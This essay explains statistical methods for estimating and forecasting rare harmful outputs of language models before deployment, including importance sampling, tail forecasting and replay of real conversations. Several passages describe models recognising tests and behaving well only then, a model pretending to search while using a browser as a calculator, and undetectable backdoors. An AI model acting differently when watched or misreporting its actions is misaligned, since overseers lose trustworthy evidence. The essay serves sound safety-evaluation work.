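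Sampling from Q can still miss a failure that Q doesn't make more common. If a fourth word also causes failures on its own, and occurs in one message in a million, the true failure rate is two in a million. A tester who doesn't know about that word would still get an estimate of about one in a million in nearly every run. Active testing likewise usually misses errors that it is unlikely to select.

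In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to find a good Q automatically. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of random English words or hexadecimal characters. Each distribution draws every token (a word or part of a word) independently, with probabilities given by a formula. The rare event was that the model gave one particular token the highest probability of coming next.

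They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and kept target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no examples of the target token.

One of their importance sampling methods chooses each input token independently. It uses gradients to measure how much each token would raise the model's score for the target token, then samples the helpful ones more often. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models depend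 more on such combinations.

### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the output's probability from the model's activations on ordinary inputs.

The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the list of numbers from which the model calculates its final scores in each run. It splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns n runs into n² artificial lists, so 65,536 runs give over four billion. The estimate is the share of these lists that would make the model choose the target token.

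For example, suppose an output requires both parts to be unusually high, and each part is that high once in 10,000 runs. The method can estimate the output's probability as one in 100 million without observing it. But this estimate is correct only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If their extreme values tend to occur together, the true probability is higher.

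A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero.

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalises underestimates, which give false reassurance, more than overestimates. Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

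Before scoring, each method's estimates were adjusted with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A tester without known probabilities can't make that adjustment, so results in practice could be worse.

They remain interested in extrapolation because some rare outputs are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as random.

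These experiments are very different from a test of a chatbot, because the tokens in real prompts aren't independent and most harmful outputs are longer than one token.

### Estimating rare answers from larger models

For a fixed prompt, the tester can apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the tested model by adding a vector to its activations so that harmful answers become more likely. They sample answers from this version and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

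The unsafe version has to stay similar to the original, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.1 for each of 100 tokens, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. The method therefore mixes the two versions, or switches back to the original after the first part of the answer. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

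The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, and the comparison samples of 10,000 answers are too small to confirm a probability of one in a million. But a tester can't treat one wording as representative of a question.

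Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead of its activations. They train a copy to produce the rare event more often, and limit this change whenever the importance weights become too uneven. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For one group of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the copy.

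This training requires a signal that rises as an output gets closer to the rare event, but no examples of the event itself. Such a signal is easy to define if the event is the appearance of certain tokens, and harder if the event is an agent deleting important data. Both methods also require access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

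Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest prompts in a larger deployment. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability contains information even if no test answer was actually harmful. They convert it to a score:

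ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The highest score among N prompts is below ψ with probability

(1 − S(ψ))ᴺ ≈ exp(−N · S(ψ))

According to extreme value theory, the highest of many values often follows a Gumbel distribution, for which this probability is exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)), where μ and β are constants. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

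log S(ψ) = −ψ/β + μ/β − log N = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds, it sets S to 1/n and solves for the score:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its previous line.)

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line puts one prompt in 100 at an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 at one in 10,000 or more. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also multiplies the exponent by two thirds:

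| One prompt in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The chance of at least one failure in a deployment is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that prompt i elicits a failure and the product runs over all prompts. This chance can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. With a million prompts that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, at least one failure is practically certain.

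Jones and colleagues tested the method with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The table's errors for the chance of at least one failure are for forecasts from 1,000 prompts to deployments of 10,000 to 500,000. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

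| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. In the paper, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

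The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method also correctly forecast whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

### When the forecast breaks

The forecast relies on a straight tail, but extreme value theory doesn't guarantee one. The highest value can follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight tail, or either of two other distributions. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts get rarer.

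The test also has to include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains text in an unusual encoding, and the model has a 50% chance of failing on it. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a prompt. A deployment of ten million prompts would include about 100 of them and have about 50 failures, which a line fitted to the other prompts could not predict.

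Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates on real prompts. They took prompts labeled toxic in WildChat and scored each by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the highest score was too low. They propose training models to have straighter tails, but this training changes the model, so the tester would have to repeat the other tests.

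Jones and colleagues didn't test changes in the kinds of prompt, and their largest deployments were at most three orders of magnitude bigger than their tests. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million queries a day is an increase of five orders of magnitude. A tester can at least check forecasts over smaller increases by using 1,000 prompts to predict the results for 100,000, then measuring those results.

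Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own estimates, using 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They put a random 30% of the rewordings in the test and the other 70% in the simulated deployment, and the forecasts were accurate. But such a split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the result doesn't show that the method works for new requests.

### Telling test prompts from real ones

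All these estimates apply only to the prompts in the test. The distribution shift between those prompts and real ones can be large. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

To measure how much test prompts differ from real ones, the tester can train a domain classifier to tell them apart, using the test prompts and a random sample of real ones. A common measure of the classifier's success is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a random test prompt a higher "test" score than a random real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. If the AUROC is high, the tester can remove the cues that distinguish the test prompts or collect more realistic prompts.

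The tested model may detect the same cues, and it could then behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts and never fails on those, but fails on one in 1,000 other prompts. Of 10,000 test prompts, only about 100 can reveal the failure, so the chance of seeing no failures is about 90%. If the model mistakes almost no real queries for tests, it will fail about 100,000 times a day at 100 million queries, more than three times the bound of 30,000.

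Several studies have found that language models can often recognise tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same ability, reported a best AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. It also found that asking every model the question in the same words can underestimate the AUROC by up to 0.08.

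*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models with public weights. In each model, a linear classifier could use these activations to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information changes the model's answers.

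Models can also become more likely to recognise that they are being tested as training progresses. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared an early and a late version from one training run. Signs of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

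Sampling more prompts of the same kind or reweighting them doesn't solve this problem. Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, together with a method that can estimate the probability of very rare failures. Their own methods can't yet do this for realistic inputs.

### Tests built from real conversations

A more practical approach is to test the model on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

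1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, each up to a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real use and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For privacy, the researchers used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and published only totals and rates. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, which their system couldn't process. The forecasts therefore describe only part of the models' use. A company that builds its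 own product on such a model would have to replay its own logs, with its customers' permission.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. When a rate of prohibited content changed by at least that much between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven of them.

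For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the actual rates.

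To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the prompts had changed, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, while a change in users' prompts alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation. However, a new product feature could change the prompts more than these releases did.

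The same automatic graders counted misbehaviour before and after release. If they miss half of the cases both times, the forecast will still look accurate, so the comparison doesn't test the graders.

When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from OpenAI's traditional tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Despite the similar percentages for real and simulated conversations, a classifier trained on both might still be able to tell them apart.

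OpenAI checked more directly whether simulated sessions could pass for real ones with coding agents, which are harder to simulate because they read files and use other software. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another language model wrote the software's responses. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original session, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

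Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used WildChat's older conversations, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

Replaying conversations is still limited by sample size. OpenAI states that its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, such behaviour could still occur nearly 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. OpenAI therefore still uses tests designed to provoke failures.

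### Evidence beyond inputs and outputs

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing inputs and outputs cannot rule out every hidden behaviour. A tester who needs stronger assurance must therefore look at other evidence.

Records of how the model was made can help, and they should show where the training data came from, who could change the data or the code, and whether the model file that was tested is the one in use. An independent team can repeat part of the training to check these records. Examining the model's internal activations can also reveal information that its answers don't, although finding nothing suspicious doesn't prove that nothing is there.

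The company can also limit the damage from a failure that no test predicted. If a language model answers customers' messages, the company can let it draft refunds but require a person to approve any above a fixed amount. The software that enforces this limit is much simpler than the model, and engineers can check it by reading its code. The limit holds even for rare and hidden failures, as long as the model has no other way to send money.
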